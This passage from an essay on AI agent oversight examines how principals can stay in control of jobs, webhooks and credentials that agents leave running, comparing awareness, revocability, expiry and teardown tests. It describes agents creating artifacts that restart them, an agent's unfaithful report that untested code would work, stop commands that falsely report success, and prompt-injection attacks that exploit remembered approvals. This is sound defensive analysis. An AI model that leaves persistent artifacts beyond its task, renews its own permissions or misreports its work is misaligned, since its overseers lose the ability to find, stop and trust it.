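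Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from ordinary work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first reviews and their latest ones. The reason may simply be that the agents improved, which the researchers couldn't measure directly.

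Some people turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found automatic approval in 80 of them.

A defender of the awareness test can reply that these people had too many notices, and that a single list at the end of a task would work better. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may just be wrong more often, but the difference suggests that people will engage with a summary of the work. A list of six items on a Friday afternoon is manageable, but an always-on agent that adds a few artifacts every day would soon produce too many notices again, unless notices were limited to artifacts that can still act.

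The automated check is a weaker reply. It may well prevent more harm than a tired human does, but the principal still doesn't know what the agent left running.

### Knowing of a job without knowing what it does

In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Someone who approves it knows little more than that it ran. Zhao and colleagues observe that even a complete record of approvals can't show what the approver understood.

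The obvious remedy is for each inventory entry to describe effects and the evidence for them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case that shows why the evidence matters. An agent tested a plugin's startup code in isolation, with a stand-in for the program that would normally use it. The test passed, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A more faithful report would have stated only what the agent had tested.

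A good description is enough for a principal to know what an ordinary script will do, but not what the webhook will do, because the webhook starts a new agent session. No one can know more in advance than the new session's instruction and permissions. The inventory should list both, but a principal who has read them still knows much less about the webhook than about the nightly job.

### People who leave and people who share an agent

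tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* imagines a user who asks an agent for a reminder every Tuesday to check a software integration. Six months later, the user has changed teams and the company has retired the integration. The job still runs every week, using a key that no longer works and posting to a channel that someone has archived. The user ordered this job, so it met even the strictest version of the awareness test on the day the agent created it. Now nobody knows about it.

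The principal therefore has to remain aware of the artifact for as long as it exists. The usual way to ensure this is to give every artifact a named owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests attaching accountability to roles agreed in advance, which works better than naming a person because somebody normally takes over the role when its holder leaves. Organisations may not keep ownership records up to date, but if no owner is recorded, there is no assigned responsibility for a successor to take over.

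The same answer helps when several people share an agent. Suppose the analyst, the principal who assigned the task, knows about the service account, but the database administrator doesn't and would be alarmed to find it. It seems right to require notice to both, since the analyst knows why the account exists and the administrator knows what it could damage.

### The webhook

As of Monday morning, the webhook in the sales case fails nearly every version of the test. The analyst didn't order it, nobody mentioned it, and expecting a failed report to restart the agent would have taken unusual foresight. The analyst could have looked it up only with access to the reporting system's settings and some reason to look there.

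The agent could have changed this on Friday by writing to the analyst: "If the report fails, the reporting system will start me again, with access to the sales database. To prevent that, delete the webhook called sales-report-retry." An analyst who reads the message and leaves the webhook in place has accepted it. The completion test would still exclude the webhook, but the awareness test gives the better answer here because the analyst may want future failures repaired.

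But the message helps only if the analyst can act on it. In many companies, only an administrator can change the reporting system's settings. The analyst would then know that the webhook restarts the agent every night but be unable to stop it.

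## The view that persistence is supervised while it can be revoked

Under the revocability test, the webhook is supervised only while the analyst can have it stopped. If an administrator will delete it on request, it is supervised even if neither of them has thought about it since Friday.

This view is defensible, though it sounds lenient, because supervision is meant to prevent harm, and knowing about a harmful job doesn't prevent harm until somebody stops it. A principal can also stop a job without being able to predict what it will do. For example, the agent's next session is unpredictable, but anyone with the right access can delete the webhook that would start it.

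The test also depends on something people can measure, since an administrator can find out whether the nightly job can be stopped by trying to stop it. The completion test depended on what the analyst meant by "nightly", and the awareness test on what the analyst understood from a message.

### Five things to check

"We can always turn it off" may be true in one respect and false in another, so it helps to check the parts separately.

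| Part | What to check | How it could fail in the sales case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder | Who can revoke the artifact, and whether the principal can reach that person | Only one administrator can disable the service account, and that person is on holiday |
| Finding | Whether the holder can locate the artifact | The administrator searches the server, but the webhook is in the reporting system |
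| Delay | How long the artifact can act after someone revokes it | A program has already logged in and stays connected |
| Reach | Whether revocation also stops whatever the artifact started | The webhook has restarted the agent, which has created a second account |
| Finality | Whether anyone can undo the revocation, or anything counteracts it | The account goes, the report fails, and the failure restarts the agent |

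Having to find the artifact brings back a weaker form of the awareness test. The holder must be able to find the webhook when they want to revoke it, but doesn't have to keep it in mind until then. A broad enough switch removes even that requirement. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), one setting disables the program's whole scheduler, so it stops tasks that users have forgotten, but also tasks they wanted to keep.

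### Revoking the service account

Suppose the sales database runs on Google's cloud platform, and the watching process and the nightly job both log in through the service account. They exchange the account's key for an access token, a temporary pass that lasts an hour in this example, and send the token with each request instead of the key. The watching process got its latest token at 8:55 on Monday morning and has an open connection to the database. At 9:00 the administrator decides to shut the account down.

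The webhook has to go first. Otherwise the report will fail without its account, and the webhook will start a new agent session to repair it, perhaps by creating another account. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a similar trap, in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Whoever stops the agent has to disable that task beforehand. (Human programmers have sometimes set such traps deliberately, with code that acts when an employer disables their account.)

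| Minutes after 9:00 | What happens | What can still use the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The administrator deletes the webhook | The job and the watching process |
| 1 | The administrator disables the account | The watching process, wherever the change has not yet arrived |
| 3 | The change has typically spread | The open connection, if the database checks a login only at the start |
| 4 | The administrator ends the connection and disables the key | The token, on any server that has not caught up |
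| 8 or later | The slowest servers catch up | Nothing, unless someone re-enables the account and so revives the token |
| 10 | The administrator confirms that the watching process's requests are failing | The same |
| 55 | The token expires | Nothing, unless someone re-enables both the account and the key |
| 1,441 | After a day without complaints, the administrator deletes the account and its key | Nothing |

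A change of access policy typically takes two minutes to spread but can take seven minutes or more, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. The timeline is based on the assumption that disabling an account takes about as long. According to Google Cloud's *Method: projects.serviceAccounts.disable*, Google then rejects the account's existing tokens and requests for new ones, but accepts the old tokens again if someone re-enables the account. Google also recommends waiting at least 24 hours before deleting a disabled account, to see whether anything breaks. A day is long enough to expose a forgotten nightly job, but not one that runs at the end of the month.

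If the administrator had instead deleted the key and left the account alone, the watching process could have kept reading the database until 9:55. Google Cloud warns that deleting a key does not revoke short-lived credentials already issued from it.

The delay also depends on the type of credential. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reports ten trials in which researchers at the security company Aikido deleted a Google API key and then sent three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, although Google's deletion message said that a deleted key could no longer be used. Service account keys stopped working after about five seconds. One minute after an API key was deleted, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another, depending on which servers had registered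 the deletion, so one failed request is weak evidence that a deleted key has stopped working.

An hour's delay in revoking a nightly report hardly matters, but the same delay could be disastrous for an agent that can make payments. A rule based on revocability would therefore need to set a maximum delay that depends on what the artifact can do.

### Stop commands in three coding agents

Someone who wants to stop a background task on their own computer will probably use the agent's own stop command. Li and colleagues tested whether this works in Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Every run started in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes) with no internet access. For the stop test, a script replaced the model and issued each agent's own tool calls, so the results reflect the software and not a model's choices. They then inspected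 the container itself instead of trusting the tools' reports, which could be wrong. In one run, a tool had printed "deleted" for a command that the agent software had refused.

They ran the test five times for each agent, with the same result each time:

- Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.
- Codex CLI stopped exactly the right task, by sending the equivalent of Ctrl+C to its terminal session.
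- Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

If the outcomes varied by chance, five out of five runs would be compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. But scripted runs of the same software vary little by chance, so the larger uncertainty is whether the next version will behave the same way. The researchers have notified the vendors.

Gemini CLI's users at least know that they need another way to stop the process, such as the operating system's kill command. Claude Code's false report is worse because the user has no reason to look further, and the task is gone from the list they would check. A better stop command is not hard to build. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that sends an exit request to the task's whole group of processes, waits five seconds, and then kills the process if it is still running. A program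 that has moved itself into a new group could still escape, which is one reason Li and colleagues call for a stop that the software verifies. Lu would have an independent verifier check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and repeat the check whenever the relevant settings change.

Closing a session is not a substitute for a stop command. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a scheduled task in Claude Code was still there when they resumed the session. It did not run in the 200 seconds they waited, so the experiment showed that the task survives but not that it runs afterwards. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, resuming a session normally restores recurring tasks that have not expired and one-off tasks whose scheduled time has not passed.

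Pressing Esc stops a waiting loop if the agent chooses its own intervals, but neither Esc nor Ctrl+C stops a loop that runs at a fixed interval, such as every five minutes. The user has to ask Claude to cancel it or wait up to seven days for it to expire. Asking will usually work, but it makes the user's power to revoke depend on the agent's cooperation, so that power is weakest when the agent is malfunctioning. The setting that disables the scheduler doesn't have this weakness.

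### Work that has already moved on

A stop command that kills the right process does not stop work that the process has passed to another system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists problems that can remain despite the usual signs of success. An acknowledged cancellation may not have taken effect yet. When a process exits, a message it placed in a queue may still be waiting for another machine. When someone revokes a token, other credentials derived from it may still work.

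Software for building agents has this problem even with a single action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small programs without a model. In every framework, at least one set-up let an action take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled. Often the action was running on a separate thread that the cancellation could not interrupt. The damage is limited to the action in progress, but it can still be serious if that action is, for example, a payment.

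Zhu and Wang's remedy has two steps. First, the system that grants permission stops issuing anything new under the old permission, which they call a cut. Then every service that carries out actions refuses those that rely on the old permission, which they call a fence. They tested this with a worker process that had an action ready before the cancellation arrived. The action went through in both trials with cancellation alone and in the one trial with only a cut. The service rejected it in both trials with a cut and a fence. The tests ran locally with harmless records, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show that real services support it.

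The procedure can also return "indeterminate" when a service can't supply evidence that it has stopped, and waiting longer never turns that result into a success. The revocability test needs the same rule. Otherwise, an artifact that nobody can check would count as supervised just because someone had sent it a stop request.

No form of revocation undoes what an artifact has already done. As Lu points out, shutting an agent down may not reverse a change to another organisation's system or retrieve information that has already gone out.

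### Artifacts that other people rely on

Suppose that six months later, a colleague's sales forecast also reads the database through the agent's service account. The administrator can still disable the account with one command, but now hesitates because the forecast would fail. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting could cause significant economic loss.

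One response is to revoke particular grants instead of whole accounts. *VERA* (2026) requires this in systems where agents pass permissions to one another. Under its requirements, anything that still has permission from another source should keep running, and anything that has lost every source should stop, even if it belongs to another organisation. Zhu and Wang point out that if a shared worker has permission from two sources and loses one, deleting the worker would stop legitimate work, but leaving it alone might let it finish the revoked work under the remaining permission. They propose that the system explicitly move each piece of continuing work to the permission that still supports it.

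The analyst's company could avoid most of this by giving each task its own account, so that disabling one affects nothing else. If a service has to continue, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. Precise revocation needn't make an agent worse at its work. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor that withdraws a coding agent's temporary permissions once the step that needed them is over. It rejected all ten later attempts to reuse them, while a version without revocation allowed all ten. The agent was equally successful at its tasks with either version. In these controlled tests, every tool call passed through the monitor, which an ordinary server wouldn't guarantee.

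### A power that nobody uses

Suppose instead that the company stops needing the sales report, but the nightly job runs for another three years. The revocability test counts the job as supervised for all that time, because the administrator could have deleted it on any day. That seems wrong, just as it would seem wrong to say that a sleeping lifeguard is supervising the pool because she swims well enough to save someone.

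Defenders of the test can reply that regular drills should demonstrate the power to revoke. Every few months, someone picks an artifact at random and asks whoever is on duty to revoke it. They time the revocation, check what is still running, and then restore the artifact if anyone needs it. A drill would reveal whether the only person with access has left, nobody can find the webhook, or a colleague's forecast depends on the account. Drills also cause little disruption where revocation is reversible. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys*, for example, explains that users can re-enable a disabled key at any time.

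However, reversible revocation may leave an identity's registration and its trusted connections to other systems in place. For this reason, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity. Organisations therefore need to delete identities they no longer want as well as practise switching them off.

Few developers describe in detail how to recover from an agent's actions or roll them back. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public papers and other materials on agent systems, and only two clearly specified how to do this. Another 38 did so partly. The systems may have unpublished controls, and some of the papers covered other topics, but a principal relying on such material would often not know what to practise.

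Drills are worth having, but they only partly answer the objection. They show that the people responsible for shutting an artifact down are able to do it, and they draw those people's attention to it a few times a year. Between drills, somebody still has to notice that an artifact has become harmful or useless. A company could also leave an artifact off after each drill unless someone asks for it back. That would have caught the unwanted job within months, but it works because permission lapses by default, not because anyone had the power to revoke it.

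### Software that nobody can stop

Some programs have no off-switch. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, and it runs whenever someone sends it a suitable transaction. Developers can keep the power to change or pause a contract, or give it up permanently.

Tornado Cash is the best-known example of giving up the power to revoke. The service mixes cryptocurrency from many users, which makes it hard to trace who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, accusing it of facilitating over $7 billion in illicit transactions, some of them linked to North Korean hackers. Joseph Van Loon and other plaintiffs challenged the sanctions, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. The court held that the immutable contracts were not "property" under the sanctions law, because nobody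 could own them or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, 2024). The law firm BCLP notes that the people behind the service had irrevocably removed anyone's ability to control the code.

Power over a program's author is no substitute for the power to revoke the program. Imprisoning Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, could not switch off the contracts. Unlock Blockchain reports that he received a 64-month prison sentence for money laundering in May 2024.

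If an agent deployed a contract like this and described it accurately to its principal, the contract would be supervised under the awareness test but not under the revocability test. The second result is better, since the principal could do nothing but watch. The difficult case is a customer who wants a contract that nobody can stop, perhaps so that neither party to a deal can withdraw the money early. The customer can choose this, but only before the agent deploys the contract, because supervision cannot begin afterwards. Often a less drastic design is enough. BCLP points out that many organisations running decentralised networks keep some control over their services, and a contract with a pause function can pass the revocability test as long as someone still holds the key to it.

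## The view that permission must lapse unless renewed

The unwanted nightly job that ran for three years passed the revocability test because the administrator could have deleted it on any day. Under the expiry test, its permission would have had to expire after a set period, perhaps 90 days, unless someone renewed it. Once the company stopped needing the report, nobody would have had a reason to renew the permission, and the job would have stopped within three months.

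The other tests all fail when people forget, because somebody has to notice that the task is over, remember the webhook or decide to use the off-switch, usually when they have no reason to be thinking about the agent. Expiry works even if nobody acts, just as a hotel key card stops opening the door at checkout time, so the hotel doesn't have to chase guests who take their cards home.

Expiry also works when nobody can reach the artifact. Someone has to know where to send a stop command, and the command has to arrive. A credential with an end date stops working even if the only person who knew about it has left the company.

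### Leases in distributed computing

The idea comes from a problem that Gray and Cheriton (1989) described in *Leases*. Workstations fetch files from a central server and keep local copies for speed. Before changing a file, the server has to get approval from every workstation that relies on a copy. But a crashed workstation can't reply, so the server could wait forever.

They solved this by letting each workstation rely on its copy for a limited term, such as ten seconds. After that, the workstation must check with the server before using the copy again. If a workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. It doesn't need a reply, because no lease is still in force by then.

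A short lease means a short wait when a machine fails, but more messages in normal use. If a workstation reads files R times a second and a lease lasts t seconds, each request covers about 1 + Rt reads, so the share of reads that still need a check is

1 / (1 + Rt)

Short leases gave Gray and Cheriton most of the benefit. They measured 0.864 reads a second, and at that rate a ten-second lease removes about 90% of the checks. A 30-second lease would remove about 96%, a small gain for a much longer wait.

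Two details matter for agents. The server sets the length of the lease, but the workstation controls when to request an extension, and one that sends requests early will keep sending them even when nobody is using the file. The method also assumes that machines may crash but will otherwise follow the protocol. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions might ignore its own expiry date, so the service it calls has to check that date. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes this a general requirement for multi-agent systems, because a hijacked model that controls access can grant itself access.

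### Credentials and approvals with an end date

Companies already use leases for passwords and keys. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* describes Vault, a program that issues credentials on request. Every credential Vault generates this way has a lease, even if the credential is meant to last forever, so the program using it has to check in regularly to renew the lease or get a new credential.

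*AgentCap* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Each permission token has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls, and a gateway checks both before each action. If an agent passes its permission to another agent, the new token can't expire later than the old one or allow more calls, so a chain of agents can't extend the original permission.

With just-in-time access, an agent receives a permission only when a step needs it and loses it soon afterwards. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, a coding agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. When the change extends to a second file, the agent requests access to that file and loses it once the tests pass. *HearthNet* (2026), a smart-home system, refuses a command from an agent that has crashed and come back with an expired lease. The agent has to catch up on the current state of the home and request permission again.

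People's approvals can also have end dates. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* describes bundles of permissions that an administrator gives to an agent for a limited time. According to Microsoft, a human sponsor gets a warning as the end date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access. Permissions that an administrator assigns directly, without such a bundle, don't expire.

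So the technology exists, but researchers who study agents have paid it little attention. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they reviewed dealt with what authorises an agent's stored state to influence its actions. Researchers usually treat credentials as configuration to set up once, and the reviewers found almost no work on retiring a token when the permission behind it lapses. Their collection is incomplete and covers research more than commercial products like Vault. Still, a developer who builds an agent from published designs will find much more advice on storing credentials than on retiring them.

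### How long a forgotten credential stays live

Suppose people forget credentials at a steady rate, and the company reviews its credentials every 90 days and removes the ones nobody needs. A forgotten credential stays live for up to 90 days, depending on how soon the next review comes, and for 45 days on average. With a one-hour lease that nobody renews, it stays live for at most an hour, and for 30 minutes on average. If the company forgets one credential a day, it would have about 45 forgotten credentials still live at a typical moment with reviews, and usually none with leases.

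Both figures are best cases. The 45 days assume that every review happens on time and finds every forgotten credential. If a review finds each one with probability p, the average becomes

45 + 90(1 − p)/p days

because a credential survives (1 − p)/p reviews on average and each adds 90 days. Reviews that find 80% of forgotten credentials give an average of 67.5 days, and reviews that find half give 135. Reviews also depend on somebody organising them. When a customer asked in May 2026 about making people periodically confirm that they still use an agent, Microsoft (2026) replied that its product supported such reviews but that they were still manual.

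The one-hour maximum holds only if the lease lapses when people forget to renew it, every service checks the expiry time, and nothing created with the credential outlasts it. If a program renews the lease, there is no maximum.

The comparison is also unfair to reviews, because it sets an hour against 90 days. A nightly report needs permission for months, and no one will renew it 24 times a day. With a 90-day lease that only a person can renew, a forgotten credential stays live for 45 days on average, the same as with perfect reviews. The lease's real advantage is that the credential stops working if nobody gets around to the review, whereas without a lease it keeps working until the next review, if there is one.

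### Approvals that outlast their circumstances

Coding agents often remember a user's approval so that they don't have to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, studied whether an attacker could exploit these old approvals. In the attack, which they call residual authority replay, the user approves an action during harmless work, and the agent's software later allows a harmful action because it matches the earlier approval.

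Four of the eight coding agents in the study turned approvals into reusable rules, which varied greatly in breadth. Goose saved the tool's name, so after one harmless task it stopped asking for approval of any later test actions that would otherwise have needed it. Gemini CLI stopped asking about 12% of these actions after one task and 84% after 64 tasks. Codex and OpenCode, which matched commands more closely, reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

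The researchers then ran 508 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. They gave six models the same attacks after histories of 0 to 64 harmless tasks. An attack succeeded only if the model attempted the harmful action, an old approval allowed it, and the action worked. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after 64 tasks, the three rates were 47.6%, 99.5% and 74.1%, which multiply to an overall success rate of 35.1%.

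| Model, after 64 harmless tasks | Attempted the harmful action | Attack success, approvals remembered by tool | Attack success, approvals remembered by exact resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.6% | 35.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 27.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2% | 23.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4% | 11.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

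With no remembered approvals, the success rate was zero for every model. The old approvals removed the permission prompt that would have stopped the harm, but they didn't make the models more willing to do it, so a model that almost never attempted the action was hardly affected.

The zero is a little too low, however, because the experiment counted an attack as stopped whenever it reached an approval prompt. Real users approve nearly all such prompts, including many dangerous ones, so asking users again would prevent fewer attacks than these figures suggest.

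A further test used the real approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 command-line tasks, with five repetitions of each. The approved action stayed the same while something around it changed, so a familiar command might, for example, load an attacker's version of a software library. Old approvals raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The rate rose only a little for Codex, which has narrower rules.

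This is good evidence that remembered approvals are dangerous, but weaker evidence that they should expire after a set time. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of tasks between approval and attack and didn't test time limits. A busy agent could finish 64 tasks in a day, and with Goose one task was enough, so an approval that lasted 24 hours could still have let the attacks through. The rule that reduced attack success to zero while still remembering approvals tied each one to the current task, which is closer to the completion test. It also meant asking again for every new task, which remembered approvals are supposed to avoid.

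An approval should therefore lapse when its circumstances change as well as when its time runs out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents recheck the conditions that made an approved action safe, but leave open how to identify those conditions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) addresses a similar problem with the agent itself, whose model, memory or tools may change after someone grants it permission. If the company replaces the model behind its reporting agent in week two, a 90-day lease will continue for another eleven weeks unless the replacement requires a renewal.

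### Who may renew

An agent that can renew its own lease can keep its permission indefinitely. Developers can easily allow this by accident because automatic renewal is normal in ordinary software. Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)* describes a component that by default renews an application's leases shortly before they expire. The component also revokes them when the application shuts down normally. If the application crashes, renewals stop and the credentials lapse.

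Automatic renewal therefore works well for cleaning up after programs that have died, but unsupervised persistence concerns programs that are still running. The process watching the sales database would renew its lease on time for years, just as an idle workstation in Gray and Cheriton's system could keep extending leases on files that nobody was reading.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent request a renewal but not grant one. In Santos-Grueiro's monitor, reopening a permission that has ended requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of the work. Nothing the agent writes can reopen it. Microsoft's system similarly lets an agent request access for itself, but sends the request to approvers the administrator chose.

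The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* points out that test results and error rates often come from the same session that would receive more permission. It proposes a fixed ceiling on the agent's permissions. Good performance can expand what the agent may do under that ceiling, but nothing that happens during the session can raise it.

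A ceiling on total duration would prevent endless renewals. Spring renews a lease only until its "terminal expiry", after which the program needs a new credential. A company could similarly allow 90-day renewals of an agent's permission for up to a year, then require someone to justify the permission again. It would also need to stop the agent from obtaining a new credential under the old approval. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, found this problem with tokens that work only once. When an agent retried a task or recovered from a crash, the system could issue a new token, and the agent could carry out one approved action several times. Two designs, both of which kept a lasting record of how often each approval had been used, prevented the repeats.

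A cap does little if the initial lease is very long. A key that expires in 2036 has an end date, but it will probably last longer than the sales report, the agent and the analyst's job. As with delays in revocation, a rule would need a maximum lease that depends on what the permission allows, perhaps 90 days for reading sales figures and far less for making payments.

### Renewing without looking

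People can also renew permissions out of habit. Suppose that a sponsor looks at an unneeded 90-day permission and renews it anyway with probability q. By the same reasoning as for missed reviews, it lasts on average

45 + 90q/(1 − q) days

If sponsors were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, who missed about 86% of the dangerous commands, an unneeded permission would last about 600 days. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a request every three months is easier to take seriously than one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon. But it shows that a lease gives little protection when sponsors click "renew" every time, even though it works when they ignore the request.

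Shorter leases make the problem worse by producing more requests. The best arrangement probably has two layers. The agent's software renews a one-hour token automatically, and a person renews the permission behind it every few months. A stolen token soon becomes useless, and the person gets four requests a year instead of thousands. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a short-lived machine credential identifies the program but not the user who delegated the work, which is another reason to keep the layers separate.

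A renewal request should also make it easy to say no. A sponsor might approve "Renew access for sales-report-agent?" without thinking. If the request also shows that nobody has opened the report since June, the sponsor has a reason to let the permission lapse.

### Services that stop at the wrong moment

The most serious practical objection is that expiry can stop something people need. Spring's documentation advises against switching off automatic renewal, because the application can then lose access to services it relies on. Backups are again the worst case, because people tend not to notice that one is missing until they need it.

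A warning before expiry helps only if somebody receives it, so it should go to a role with a deputy rather than only to one employee, who may have left. When the date passes, the system can suspend the artifact before deleting it, so that anyone who still needs it can get it back quickly. If the artifact is a backup, its expiry should also raise an alarm.

These measures reduce the harm from unwanted interruptions but do not eliminate it. Defenders of the view have to accept that some useful services will stop because the person who should have renewed them was on holiday. They can reasonably reply that if permission did not lapse, useless and dangerous services would continue for the same reason.

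### Artifacts that need no credential

Some artifacts can act without a credential. If the agent had left a cron job that deletes old files on the analyst's server, the job would run under the server's own user account without needing a valid token.

Expiry, like revocation, can come too late to stop work already under way. Zhu and Wang point out that a service may later complete an operation that a token authorised without checking the token again. They treat a credential's expiry as evidence only that one route is closed.

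Even the expiry of a credential can fail. When Vault creates a temporary account in an outside database, it must have the database remove the account to end the lease. HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager* explains that after six failed attempts, Vault deletes its record of the lease even though the outside system hasn't revoked the access. A credential with a built-in end date avoids this problem because the service that receives it can check the date itself.

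The best reply is to put the lease on the artifact as well as on the credential. Anthropic does this for recurring tasks within a Claude Code session. Seven days after its creation, a task runs one last time and deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Users who want a task to run longer can recreate it or move it to a more durable scheduler. Claude also has the tool that creates these tasks, so it could in principle replace an expiring task with a new one. The limit therefore stops forgotten tasks, but preventing an agent from extending its own task would also require a rule about who may recreate it.

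Another option is to put the time limit on the whole environment in which the agent works, so that everything inside it ends together.

### The key that never expires

The service account's key fails the expiry test from the moment the agent creates it on Friday, even though the analyst wants a report every night, knows about the key and could have it cancelled.

Each token expires after an hour, but the nightly job's access never lapses because the job exchanges the key for a new token whenever it needs one. In effect, the key gives the job permission to renew its own lease forever.

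To pass the test, the agent could have asked for 90 days of access to the sales database, with the analyst's role as sponsor. The job would still collect its own one-hour tokens, but only until the 90 days ended. The nightly job and the webhook would need the same end date, and the webhook's new agent sessions could not create anything that outlasted it. Two weeks before that date, the analyst would get a message showing how often people had opened the report. If nobody replied, the report would stop, and anyone who still wanted it would notice the next morning.

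## Disposable environments and teardown by default

All four tests require someone to judge every artifact separately. One engineering proposal would make most of those judgments unnecessary. The company gives the agent a temporary computer for each task, copies out the approved results, and then destroys the computer and everything on it (teardown). This would remove the watching process and the memory note, so nobody would need to decide which definition of supervision is right to deal with them.

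The temporary computer is usually a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own. Because of this, a virtual machine is generally slower to start but harder to escape from.

### From clean image to confirmed removal

Suppose the analyst's company had worked this way when it wanted the sales report fixed. Friday afternoon would have gone as follows:

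1. **Clean image.** The agent's software starts a container from an image, a stored template that holds the operating system and the reporting code but nothing from earlier tasks.
2. **Scoped credentials.** A service outside the container issues a one-hour token that can read the sales database. The token can't create accounts or change the reporting system.
3. **Work.** The agent installs what it needs, finds the fault and tests a repair. Inside the container it can create as many jobs and processes as it likes.
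4. **Export.** The agent puts the corrected script and a proposed schedule in an outgoing folder. Software outside the container compares them with a list of permitted outputs, and the analyst approves them. A log of the session leaves by a route that the agent can't edit.
5. **Termination.** The company cancels the token, stops the container and deletes its disk.
6. **Check.** A program that doesn't rely on the agent confirms that the container has gone and that the old token no longer works.

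The order of the last steps matters because, as Casheekar and Tangirala point out, restoring a shared system protects later runs only when no pending operation can change it again. They also consider it insufficient to say in general terms that the environment was "cleaned up", because that doesn't identify what was restored or how it was verified.

If the agent had had broad permissions and created the same six artifacts as before, teardown would have removed only four of them: the watching process, the memory note, the log and the nightly job. Monday's report would therefore not have arrived unless someone had exported the job. The service account and the webhook would have survived, because they exist in the company's cloud platform and the reporting system. Only the narrow token in step 2 stops the agent from creating those two, so restricting the credentials is as important as destroying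 the container.

### Export rules

An export rule determines what may leave the container. For many tasks it can be strict. For example, an agent that summarises a contract needs to export only one document, so software can reject everything else.

The sales report is a harder case because its script and schedule will both take effect later. The rule should therefore treat exported data differently from anything that can run. A spreadsheet might need only an automatic check, while a scheduled job should also have a named owner and an end date. The difference isn't always obvious from the file type, since text such as the memory note can work as an instruction.

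The analyst therefore still has to apply the four tests at export, but only to two items and while the task is fresh in mind. As under the completion test, an artifact that nobody mentions is deleted.

### A government precedent

The idea predates today's agents. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2020, includes a control called SI-14, or non-persistence. As reproduced in Aerospace Corporation's *SI-14*, the control has an organisation choose components that start "in a known state" and end when a session ends, at regular intervals, or both. Ending with the session resembles the completion test, and ending at intervals resembles automatic expiry.

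Optional additions extend the control beyond whole machines. Cloudaware's *SI-14(2) Non-persistence* calls for organisations to delete information when they no longer need it, and its *SI-14(3) Non-persistence* calls for them to close a connection after it has served its request or gone unused for a while.

NIST's explanation, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, is about outside attackers. NIST assumes that skilled adversaries will eventually succeed in some attacks, and that short-lived components give them less time. Teardown is just as effective at removing a leftover process that the company's own agent created.

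This is more a precedent for the technique than for a legal requirement. VMware's compliance documentation, based on an older edition of the catalogue, lists SI-14 as not required for federal systems in the "moderate" category.

### The reaper

A user may close the browser while the agent is still working, or the program that should have destroyed the environment may crash. Platforms handle these abandoned runs with a reaper, a process that finds and removes them after a time limit.

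TanStack's *Reaping & Retention*, part of the documentation for a set of programming tools, describes one in detail. When a user disconnects, the agent carries on in its sandbox, and the software records the time. The reaper then makes regular sweeps through the disconnected runs:

- If the user has been gone for longer than the limit, 30 minutes in the documentation's example, the reaper cancels the run and destroys the sandbox.
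- If there is time left, it reads the end of a journal inside the sandbox, where a marker shows whether the agent's process has exited.
- If the marker is there, the reaper saves the transcript and destroys the sandbox.
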